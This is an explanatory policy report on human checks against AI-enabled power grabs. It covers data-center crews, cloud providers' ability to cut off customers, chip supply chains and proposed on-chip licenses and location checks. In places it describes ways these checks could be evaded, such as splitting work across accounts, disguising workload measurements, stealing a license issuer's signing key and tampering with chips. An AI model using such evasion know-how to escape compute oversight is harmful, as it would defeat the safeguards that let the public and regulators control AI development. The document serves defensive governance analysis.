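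Operators remain wary of giving AI much control. Donnellan and colleagues asked which decisions operators would leave to an adequately trained AI system. About 71% would let it analyze sensor data and alarms, but only 31% would let it adjust equipment settings, such as cooling temperatures, within fixed limits. Only 16% would let it reconfigure power or cooling equipment. The share that would allow none of the listed uses rose from 6% to 9% in a year. These are opinions, and they may change quickly once the tools improve.

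Robots have long fetched tapes in storage libraries, and some now patrol data centers with cameras. Replacing standard servers in standard racks is the obvious next job because it is so repetitive. Forecasts of fully unstaffed sites go well beyond this and often come from companies that sell automation. Even the vendors IT Brew interviewed expected people to keep handling emergencies and unusual faults.

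Ascierto and colleagues predicted in 2021 that automation was unlikely to reduce staffing needs before 2025. In the 2026 survey, 53% of operators had trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier, and Microsoft was still recruiting for Mount Pleasant. The shortage of electrical skills has grown fastest, with 38% of operators reporting one, up from 25% in 2023.

Repairing high-voltage equipment, fixing leaking pipes and restarting a damaged site will probably be among the last jobs automated, because each case is different and a mistake can kill someone or destroy expensive hardware. Guards may also stay, if only because owners want a person to be responsible for who enters. But a leader could fill such a small crew with loyalists, as he could the last research jobs at an AI developer.

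### What the law and unions allow

In the United States, most private-sector employees may strike over pay, hours or working conditions, with or without a union. Employers generally can't fire them for striking, but can hire permanent replacements in an ordinary dispute over pay. Union contracts often forbid strikes during the contract's term and usually let management decide what work is done.

The law protects a technician who objects to a particular run much less. Employees generally can't stay at work and refuse selected tasks, so an employer could lawfully fire someone who repairs every cluster except the suspicious one. A strike over whom an AI model will obey might not count as a dispute about working conditions.

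Strikers also have to take reasonable care not to leave the employer's property in immediate danger. In *Glacier Northwest v. Teamsters* (2023), the US Supreme Court allowed a concrete company to sue a union whose drivers had walked out with wet concrete in their trucks. Electricians who abandoned a running turbine might face a similar lawsuit. Strikers are safest from such lawsuits if they give notice and hand the equipment over in good order, but striking this way also does the least to stop the run.

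Many data-center workers may be in a weak position to strike. AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*, a guide for opponents of data centers, describes many operating jobs as low-paid, temporary and subcontracted. Microsoft describes them as "highly skilled jobs", and both descriptions probably fit some workers at the same site. Microsoft (2024) lists both electrical engineers and security contractors among its operations roles in Wisconsin. Subcontracting makes refusal harder because the owner can replace a whole contractor without firing anyone.

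Skilled strikers aren't necessarily safe from replacement either. In 1981 US air traffic controllers went on strike, which was illegal for federal employees, and President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept a reduced flight schedule running. A data center would need far fewer substitutes. The shortage of electricians would slow the hiring of a permanent crew, but a company with dozens of sites could send staff from the others, and a head of state could send army engineers.

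### Keeping people by rule

A law or contract could keep people necessary even if the work itself no longer requires them. For instance, it could require two people from different employers to be present before anyone restores power to a large cluster or reconnects its network. Neither could act alone, and the owner could not dismiss both.

Such a rule would be cheap. Keeping two posts filled at all times takes about ten people, or $2 million a year at an assumed $200,000 each. Outage cost estimates range from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute, according to Malik. At $100,000 a minute, staffing both posts for a year would cost as much as 20 minutes of downtime.

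Safety is a better reason for caution, because someone who sees smoke must be able to cut the power without looking for a second key holder. The rule should therefore let one person stop the cluster but require two to restart it. But one careless, bribed or angry employee could then shut down computing that a hospital uses, as well as computing used to plot a power grab, so each emergency switch should cover only a small part of the site where possible.

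Local governments can already impose conditions like these through permits. AI Now Institute recommends conditional permits, which can be revoked if the owner breaks the terms. Its goals are environmental and community protections, but a permit could also require a minimum crew or independent key holders. A town might not enforce those terms, however. Abilene gave Stargate an 85% tax abatement to attract investment, and a city that has done that will be reluctant to shut the data center down.

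A required crew could also become a formality. People whose only job is to turn a key after machines have done everything else will gradually lose the skill to spot trouble, and the company will see them as an expense and lobby to remove them. Like any other approvers, they would also need to know what a run was for, which nobody can tell from the power room.

Even well-informed key holders would control only work that requires someone to touch the equipment. Once the cluster has power and a network connection, an administrator in another city can start a new job on it without asking anyone in the building.

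## Can cloud providers withhold computing from a customer?

Many AI developers rent computing from a cloud provider, which can cut off their access remotely. But the provider can't read most of what its customers run, and a large developer can often switch to a competitor. Some of the biggest developers own their data centers, so no outside cloud company can refuse them.

### How a provider cuts a customer off

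A customer's account records who pays and which people or programs may issue commands. A quota caps how many chips the account can use. For a large training run, the customer usually reserves a block of chips for months and may run its own scheduler on them. The provider still controls the software that assigns machines to accounts, the network that connects the machines and often the storage.

The provider can refuse at any of these points, with different effects. Lowering the quota stops the customer from adding machines but does not affect the current run. Disabling the account locks out the customer's staff, though a job already under way may continue. Closing the outside network connection would almost immediately stop a model from serving users, but a training run with its data inside the cluster could continue. To be sure of stopping the training run, the provider has to shut down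 the machines or disconnect them from each other.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rates cutting off an account as highly feasible and notes that providers already do it widely. A provider can also slow a customer's jobs or stop only one of them. These options make rented computing easier to control than chips that have been sold. A provider can end remote access at any time, but a government can't recall a chip after export (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*).

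A customer that is cut off still has its model if it keeps a copy elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which can be copied in under three minutes over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. Finding another 100,000 free chips could take months, so the provider's leverage comes mainly from the shortage of large clusters.

### What the provider can see

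Providers collect a lot of information to bill customers and keep machines working. The table summarizes what Heim and colleagues learned about this from privacy policies, public data and interviews with providers.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Often |
| Type of chips and hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
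| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably by working more slowly |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably by working more slowly |
| Code, training data and settings | Normally no | Already hidden |

A cloud provider can estimate the size of a run from billing records alone. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the running time. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 990 trillion operations a second. If 40,000 of them run for 90 days at a third of their top speed, they do about 10^26 operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. This estimate is an upper limit for any one run, because the customer may have divided the chips among several jobs.

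Providers have to rely more on guesswork to tell what kind of job a customer is running. Researchers have trained software to recognize different types of AI job from measurements of the chips, with 95% accuracy in one test. Heim and colleagues doubt the software would be as accurate in a commercial cloud, where hardware and software vary more and some customers may disguise their work. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

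Confidential computing hides a job's contents more thoroughly, because the chip keeps code and data in a protected area that even the provider can't read. The same hardware could also help an overseer, because it can produce a signed proof that a particular program, such as a safety test, ran without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully validated these proofs in commercial use. A proof would also cover only what someone thought to check.

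A cloud provider can switch off a customer's machine even if the data on it is encrypted and the provider can't read it, but it is hard to know when to do so.

### Turning the provider into a checkpoint

Banks must check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. Egan and Heim propose similar "know your customer" rules for anyone renting enough computing to train a leading model. The provider would verify the company, its directors and its real owners, and ask what the computing is for. It would then watch for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose and report high-risk customers to the government.

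A developer might try to get around this by spreading its work over several accounts or providers, much as some bank customers split their money into smaller amounts when US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. To notice, providers would have to compare records, which US antitrust law may restrict because they are competitors. Compliance also depends on enforcement. Regulators largely neglected the bank reporting law from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

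Identity checks would do little to prevent the power grabs that Forethought describes, because a chief executive who wants a model loyal to himself runs a company the provider has known for years. Asking about the purpose of the run is more promising, but the company could truthfully answer "training our next model" without mentioning the planned loyalty.

Access could also depend on evidence. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a developer could have to submit audit results before the provider releases chips for a very large deployment. Heim and colleagues suggest withholding computing for large training runs until the developer has notified the government or obtained approval, and pausing any run that uses more computing than its approval allows.

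Sastry and colleagues prefer that a regulator set the conditions and the provider enforce them, because a provider earns money by granting access. This would fit joint approval well, since the provider would only have to confirm that the required people had agreed, without reading the customer's code. Who appoints those people would then matter more than the provider's opinion of the run.

Inference would be harder to check than training. A training run usually belongs to one large customer with a long reservation, whereas inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that nobody has worked out how customer checks would operate for inference. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor or control inference and judges that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But he considers none of them adequate against a highly capable state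 that runs the models itself, as a head of state would be doing if he used government data centers to run a loyal AI workforce. These ratings are largely one person's judgment, though a second rater checked seven.

### What the law requires in late 2026

US rules on cloud computing target foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify foreign customers' identities and determine whether they were training AI models, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy of the text, lists the proposal as not enacted. The 2023 executive order that required developers to report large training runs is no longer in force.

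A stricter rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a license to ship advanced AI chips if they know that a data center will use them to give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to a large amount of computing. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold.

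The rule also covers computing rented through intermediaries. If a data center refuses to give information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that data centers already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license to continue. The deadline is therefore in mid-February 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule leaves unclear which existing arrangements qualify, and advises companies to prepare for possible interruptions.

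Governments can therefore require approval for access to rented computing, even at levels far below the largest AI clusters. But this approval comes from one government. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, a White House body, directed the writing of the rule, and all of these offices answer to the president. The rule also doesn't require an American provider to ask an American developer what a run is for. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on the developer, rather than the cloud provider, once a model's training exceeds 10^25 operations.

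### Counting the companies that could refuse

Vertical integration means that one owner controls several layers of AI development. Google, for example, trains models, runs a cloud, owns data centers and designs its own AI chips. At the other extreme, a developer might rent all its computing from one provider.

The table places five developers on this scale. Companies rarely say where a run takes place, so the count assumes that each developer's largest run uses its largest known site. The count leaves out landlords, power companies and chip makers.

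| Developer | Where it gets its computing | Outside cloud companies that could stop its largest run | Other large providers it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Mainly its own data centers | 0 | Little need for them |
| Meta | Mainly its own, some rented | 0 | CoreWeave, Google |
| SpaceXAI | Its own Colossus sites | 0 | None of similar size known |
| Anthropic | Rented, with Amazon's New Carlisle the largest site | 1 (Amazon) | Google, Microsoft |
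| OpenAI | Rented, with Oracle's Abilene the largest site | 1 (Oracle) | Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, Google |

Each provider's veto is weaker when a developer can choose among several. Oracle could stop a run at Abilene today, but could stop it for good only if every other provider with enough free chips also refused. Suppose a developer can choose among four providers, and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing a suspicious run. The chance that all four refuse, blocking the run, is only one in 16. If the run needed consent from all four, the chance of it being blocked would be 15 in 16.

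Moving a run to another provider can be difficult, because Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs need different software, and the other provider may have no large cluster free. Anthropic already uses all three kinds of chip, which makes switching easier. A developer could also prepare for a refusal by reserving spare capacity elsewhere.

A company that owns its data center doesn't face even a temporary veto from a cloud provider. Heim and colleagues therefore argue that rules for cloud customers should also apply to a company's own AI teams. They also warn that a provider and a developer with close financial ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. To reduce the risk of collusion, Heim and colleagues suggest extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers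 and possibly limits on such partnerships.

### When providers have refused

On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would suspend the company's account at the end of the next day. Amazon had already sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline and sued, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. The site returned with a smaller hosting company after about five weeks offline.

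WikiLeaks recovered much faster, moving its site to servers in Europe within hours after Amazon stopped hosting it in December 2010. These cases show that a provider can act quickly. But neither customer needed a large AI cluster, so the cases are weak evidence of how soon a developer could resume a run on 100,000 chips.

Microsoft's dispute with Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, is closer to the problem of hidden use. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that its technology was used to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it couldn't see everything its customers did. After the reports, it opened a new review with an outside law firm.

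On September 25, 50 days after the report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. He said the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own business records and had not read the customer's data. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had already moved the recordings out of the Dutch data center, within days of the first article, and planned to transfer them to Amazon. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli government.

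Employees had protested for months, and some had occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired several of them. The protests may have influenced the decision, but Smith credited the *Guardian*'s reporting with giving the company information it couldn't get by looking at customer data. Journalists might never learn of a secret training run.

A customer can also try to use a contract to stop a provider from refusing service. In 2021 Israel signed a cloud agreement worth about $1.2 billion, called Project Nimbus, with Google and Amazon. An Israeli finance ministry lawyer said at the time that the terms barred the companies from shutting off services because of boycott pressure. In October 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners reported, based on leaked documents, that the terms also barred the companies from suspending Israel's access for breaking their terms of service. Google has said that its terms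 of service do apply. If the reports are right, the companies gave up much of their formal right to refuse service before the work began, though they kept the technical ability to switch it off.

### One company's veto or one executive's?

One executive's judgment can decide whether a provider withholds service, even in a war. Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet near Sevastopol because he believed Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet there. SpaceX also owns the Colossus sites, so at SpaceXAI the developer and the provider both answer to Musk.

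A provider could require a board vote before it cuts off a very large customer or overrides a warning about one. This would make a secret decision harder, but it would be a weaker check at a company where one person chooses the directors. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta and can replace its board. Published criteria would let outsiders compare a decision with the company's own rules, although a phrase such as "serious risk to the public" leaves executives wide discretion.

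Outside review has a partial precedent in Meta's Oversight Board, which can make binding decisions about posts and accounts. In May 2021 it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the Capitol attack, but ruled that Meta had been wrong to suspend him indefinitely and gave it six months to choose a proper penalty. Meta then limited the suspension to two years. However, the board was reviewing a case that Meta had referred to it, and it ruled four months after the suspension, by which time a training run could be over.

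A provider could have the authority to pause a run for three days on its own, with the pause ending after that unless an independent panel extended it. This would allow both a fast response and outside review. Three days is about 3% of a 90-day run, which is a tolerable delay for a mistaken alarm. The panel could also review warnings that the provider chose to ignore. No large provider is known to have such an arrangement for AI training.

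Providers have strong reasons not to use a veto against their biggest customers. OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2025 to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. That averages $60 billion a year, slightly more than Oracle's total revenue in fiscal 2025. If Oracle refused to run a suspicious job, it might lose the customer that its new data centers were built for. A law that required every provider to refuse under the same conditions would reduce this pressure, because the customer couldn't switch to a provider that would run the job.

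Customers also have good reason to fear arbitrary refusals. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell AI models that compete with those of developers who rent their chips, so refusing a developer on safety grounds could benefit the provider by delaying a rival.

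These safeguards would be hardest to apply where one company both develops the AI and provides the computing. Its cloud team could demand proof of approval before releasing the chips, but the team's managers report to the chief executive who wants the run. The chief executive could overrule a refusal unless someone outside the company had the power to keep the chips locked.

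## What can chip makers and their suppliers control?

Even a company that owns its data centers depends on the handful of firms that can make advanced AI chips, and several of those firms could cut off the supply. But they lose most of their control once the chips are delivered, because an installed chip keeps working without its maker's help. Engineers have proposed chips that would stop unless someone regularly renewed their permission to run. This would be a far stronger check, but whoever renewed the permission would gain a great deal of power.

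### From lithography machines to finished chips

Chip production starts with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto discs of silicon. The most advanced chips need the Dutch company ASML's machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make processors designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep a processor busy. TSMC also does most of the packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit.

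CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at over 90% in 2023. The table adds later estimates from the market researchers TrendForce (fabrication) and Counterpoint (memory) and from Epoch AI (design). The last column is a rough guess at how soon chip deliveries would be disrupted if the firms at a given step stopped supplying.

| Step | Main firms | Share | Effect on deliveries |
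|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | All EUV machines | After a year or more |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | TSMC about 70% of all contract chipmaking, mid-2025 | Within months |
| Memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung | About 62%, 21% and 17%, mid-2025 | When stocks run out |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Mostly TSMC | Within weeks |
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Nvidia over 60% of AI computing capacity, late 2025 | Immediately |

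A developer can try another cloud provider if one turns it away, but nobody can make an advanced AI chip without going through every step in the table. Either ASML or TSMC could therefore stop most of the industry's growth on its own.

Chip makers and their suppliers would find it much harder to stop one developer. ASML sells machines to chip factories and TSMC sells processors to designers, so neither usually deals with the company that trains a model. Nvidia is better placed to refuse a particular customer, although it sells many chips through companies that build servers. Google designs its own TPUs, so companies further up the supply chain would have to be the ones to refuse it.

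Suppliers can also be wrong about who their customers are. Huawei allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS.

### New chips and installed chips

Suppliers control who gets new chips, but a developer's power at any moment comes from the chips it has already installed. Cutting off a developer's supply stops it from adding more chips, but the installed ones keep running.

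Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the performance of leading AI clusters had been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If a project kept pace with that trend until its suppliers stopped all deliveries, after one year it would have 40% (1/2.5) of the computing power it would have had if it had stayed on the trend. After two years it would have 16%.

Wear makes this worse for the project. The table uses IBM's failure rate of 2% to 5% a month and assumes the owner could never repair or replace anything.

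| Time without deliveries | No wear | 2% lost per month | 5% lost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 63% of trend | 56% | 46% |
| 1 year | 40% | 31% | 22% |
| 2 years | 16% | 10% | 5% |

The wear columns are too pessimistic, since technicians can fix many faults, take working parts from broken machines and draw on spares.

Chip makers also supply software, including the firmware that starts a chip and the programs that let developers use it. If Nvidia stopped providing updates, the versions already installed would still work. Security flaws would go unfixed and new AI methods might perform badly, but neither would stop a run already working.

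Falling behind the trend matters mainly if rivals keep growing. A leader who already has enough chips to run a loyal AI workforce doesn't need to keep up. He can also get more out of the same chips as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, after a year the same chips could train a model that would previously have needed about 2.8 times as much computing.

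Blocking new chip sales (the flow) does not remove the chips that buyers already have (the stock). For example, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and released it in December 2024, more than a year after the United States banned sales of the H800 to China. The company had most likely bought the chips before the ban.

ASML has more influence over the machines it has delivered, because they need regular service. An early version of the Match Act, a US bill on chipmaking equipment, would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Lawmakers replaced that ban with a requirement to get US permission, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

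AI chips need no comparable service, but a maker could build in a similar dependence, which some farm machinery already has. In 2022 Russian troops took nearly $5 million of equipment from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and hauled some of it as far as Chechnya. CNN reported that the thieves couldn't start the machines because someone had locked them remotely.

### Proving what a chip is and where it is

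To lock the right chip remotely, someone must first be able to identify it. Attestation is a signed proof of what a chip is or what it is running. Nvidia builds a digital certificate into each data-center GPU during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*. The chip can then sign a message with a secret key, and a remote server can verify that the message came from that chip unaltered.

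It is harder to prove which program a whole cluster is running, though confidential computing might one day allow it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, rates this as still needing research. A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips, but the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 didn't support jobs spread over several chips. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

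Location checks are further along. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia. A server in Kuala Lumpur sends it a random number, which the chip signs and returns. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply comes back after 6 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 1,800 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 900 kilometers of the server and can't be in mainland China. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. To make it seem closer, a smuggler would have to extract the secret key it signs with.

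Engineers have demonstrated location verification on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Either would be a tiny fraction of the cost of a large AI cluster. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes the cost as feasible but not trivial, and says that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

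Location checks are designed to catch smugglers, but a chief executive or president planning a power grab would probably use chips in their declared locations. Even when a check finds a chip in the wrong place, it only raises an alarm afterward and can't disconnect the chip, as Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* points out.

### How a license would be renewed

An on-chip license is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops or slows down. Ansari describes a detailed design by James Petrie, a compute security specialist. Renewal in a system of this kind would work roughly like this:

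1. The chip leaves the factory with the license issuer's public key permanently built in and a limited allowance of computing. The allowance shrinks as the chip works.
2. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a new random number. The data center sends this number and the chip's identity to the issuer.
3. The issuer decides whether the chip may continue. It could require proof of the owner, the location or the approval of a particular run.
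4. If it agrees, the issuer uses its private key to sign a license containing the random number and a new allowance.
5. The chip checks the signature and the number, then adds the new allowance. Because the number changes each time, the owner can't reuse an old license.
6. If no valid license arrives, the allowance falls to zero and essential parts of the chip stop working.

In Petrie's design, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip would each check the license, so that disabling one would achieve little. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari suspects that blocks this small would lack room for proper defenses against tampering.

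A gentler version, which the research organization RAND calls "Offline Licensing", would cut an unlicensed chip's performance to 1% of normal. A cluster of 100,000 unlicensed chips would then do about as much work as 1,000 licensed ones.

The issuer's control depends on how long each license lasts. With weekly licenses, a 90-day training run would need about 13 renewals, and the issuer could stop the run by refusing any of them. But if the owner renewed every license just before a coup, the coup could be over before they expired. Hourly licenses would prevent this, but a fault at the issuer could then shut down every licensed cluster within an hour.

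### A supervisor beside the chip

A license can control whether a chip runs, but a more capable system could also check what the chip is doing. A family of designs called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, would add a secure processor to do this. In one version, a tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and the extra processor, which would inspect every instruction and data transfer. If someone broke into the enclosure, the system could erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip.

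The guarantees are flexible because authorized people could change the rules after the chip is sold. They might start with location checks and later add a limit on the size of a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a separate processor beside the AI chip is more promising in the near term than making the AI chip itself equally secure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers modifying existing hardware or changing only its firmware.

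RAND has also described a chip that could exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. This would make large training runs difficult without affecting small jobs. But researchers are learning to train models over slow connections, and companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights that way. Limiting connections would also do little against a leader who has finished training a model, because inference can run on small groups of chips.

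The table shows how much of all this exists. It relies mainly on Ansari's ratings from April 2026.

| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Signed proof of a chip's identity | Built into Nvidia's data-center GPUs |
| Location checks by reply time | Demonstrated on H100s |
| License that unlocks extra features | Sold by Intel for some ordinary processors |
| Tamper-resistant count of operations | Ordinary counters exist, but owners could interfere with them |
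| License that stops an AI chip | Detailed design, no working prototype |
| FlexHEG | Proposed designs, no complete system |
| License that several parties must approve | Idea only, no prototype |

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of FlexHEG is feasible, but say that early versions may be less secure and that strong physical protection could take several years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore recommends working on simpler licenses at the same time.

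New hardware would also take a long time to develop and install. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that installing it in enough data centers would take four more years. If the work began in January 2027, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Forethought estimated that AI might make these power grabs possible sometime between 2030 and 2035, so the locks could easily arrive too late.

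Chips sold before then would have no lock. If the world's computing capacity grew 2.5 times a year and every new chip had a lock, the old chips would provide 40% of the total after one year and about 6% after three. That 6% would still equal all the computing power the world had when sales of locked chips began. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that somebody would have to manage these older chips. Non-technical measures might work, such as buying the chips back, registering them or inspecting the sites that hold them.

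### Who could break the lock?

Someone attempting a power grab might own the data center, which would give them plenty of time alone with the chips. Ansari distinguishes ordinary companies from well-funded criminals and governments. Companies would mostly look for software mistakes, which good engineering can reduce. Criminals might disturb a chip's voltage while it checks a license, or work out the chip's secrets from tiny changes in power use.

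A government laboratory could open a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. That expense helps protect large clusters, because a leader who unlocked only ten chips would gain almost nothing. He would want a method that works on every chip in the cluster, such as stealing the issuer's signing key or hiding a weakness in the design before manufacture.

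Ansari argues that the realistic goal is to make tampering expensive and leave evidence that inspectors can find later. That works well for a treaty, because the countries in it can respond over months. It helps much less if the person who tampers with the chips controls the country by the time the inspectors arrive.

### What Congress is about to require

In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips, but not to requiring licenses to run them. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

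Eastland reported on December 4 that congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defense act, along with two others. The defense act has passed every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed when she wrote. The companion bills deal with supply:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers.
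- The Match Act would push US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes the broader aim as making allies stop these sales.

A separate proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese companies' use of rented chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

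None of this would require an American developer to ask anyone's permission before starting a run in the United States. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the bill doesn't require anything that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism."

Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, wants to go further. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring a license to operate advanced GPUs. A system would verify the license before a chip could connect. His proposal is the closest to an on-chip license, but he hasn't published the text, so it's unclear who would issue the licenses or on what grounds.

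The industry has argued about whether even tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the required tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Nvidia has since required some customers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which collects signed information about a chip's condition and location. Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025, and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May that it was generally available for free. In November 2026 it became a requirement for Southeast Asian companies that wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs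 in Southeast Asia*.

On November 30 Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reported that the software already covered more than 100,000 processors. That is a small fraction of the AI chips in use, and about as many as one very large cluster contains. Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

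### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia has accepted tracking, but it has argued publicly against any built-in way to disable a chip. In August 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its products, the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that hackers who found a way to use a kill switch could disable equipment all over the world. Nvidia's GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and cars as well as AI clusters.

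The essay compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake of a car it has sold. It also cites the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device from 1993 that gave officials a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and few people wanted to buy it.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to a well-designed license. Nvidia objects to secret controls that work without the user's consent, but a license could be public and its design open to inspection. The rule could also exempt chips in hospitals, cars and game consoles, since a power grab needs large clusters. An attacker who stole the issuer's key couldn't use it to send a shutdown command, because the chips stop only when their licenses run out. But the attacker could use the key to run chips that should have stopped.

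The worry about a single point of failure is much harder to answer. An attacker could cause a shutdown without breaking into any chip, just by keeping the issuer offline until the licenses expired. An honest mistake could cause one too. In July 2024, a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

Longer licenses and backup issuers would reduce the danger, but longer licenses would also give a usurper more time, and each backup issuer would be another place to steal a key. The Clipper chip is also a warning, because it created distrust without reliably giving officials the control they wanted. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could keep its encryption while defeating the government's access.

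Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may prefer chips that nobody in the United States can switch off. That preference would be reasonable, because a government could use the switch for its own ends.

### A handful of firms and one license issuer

ASML and TSMC are among the strongest checks on the growth of AI computing, judged by whether their consent is necessary. But they have almost no say over chips already installed. A license that had to be renewed every week or every day would change that by requiring somebody's consent for as long as the chip runs.

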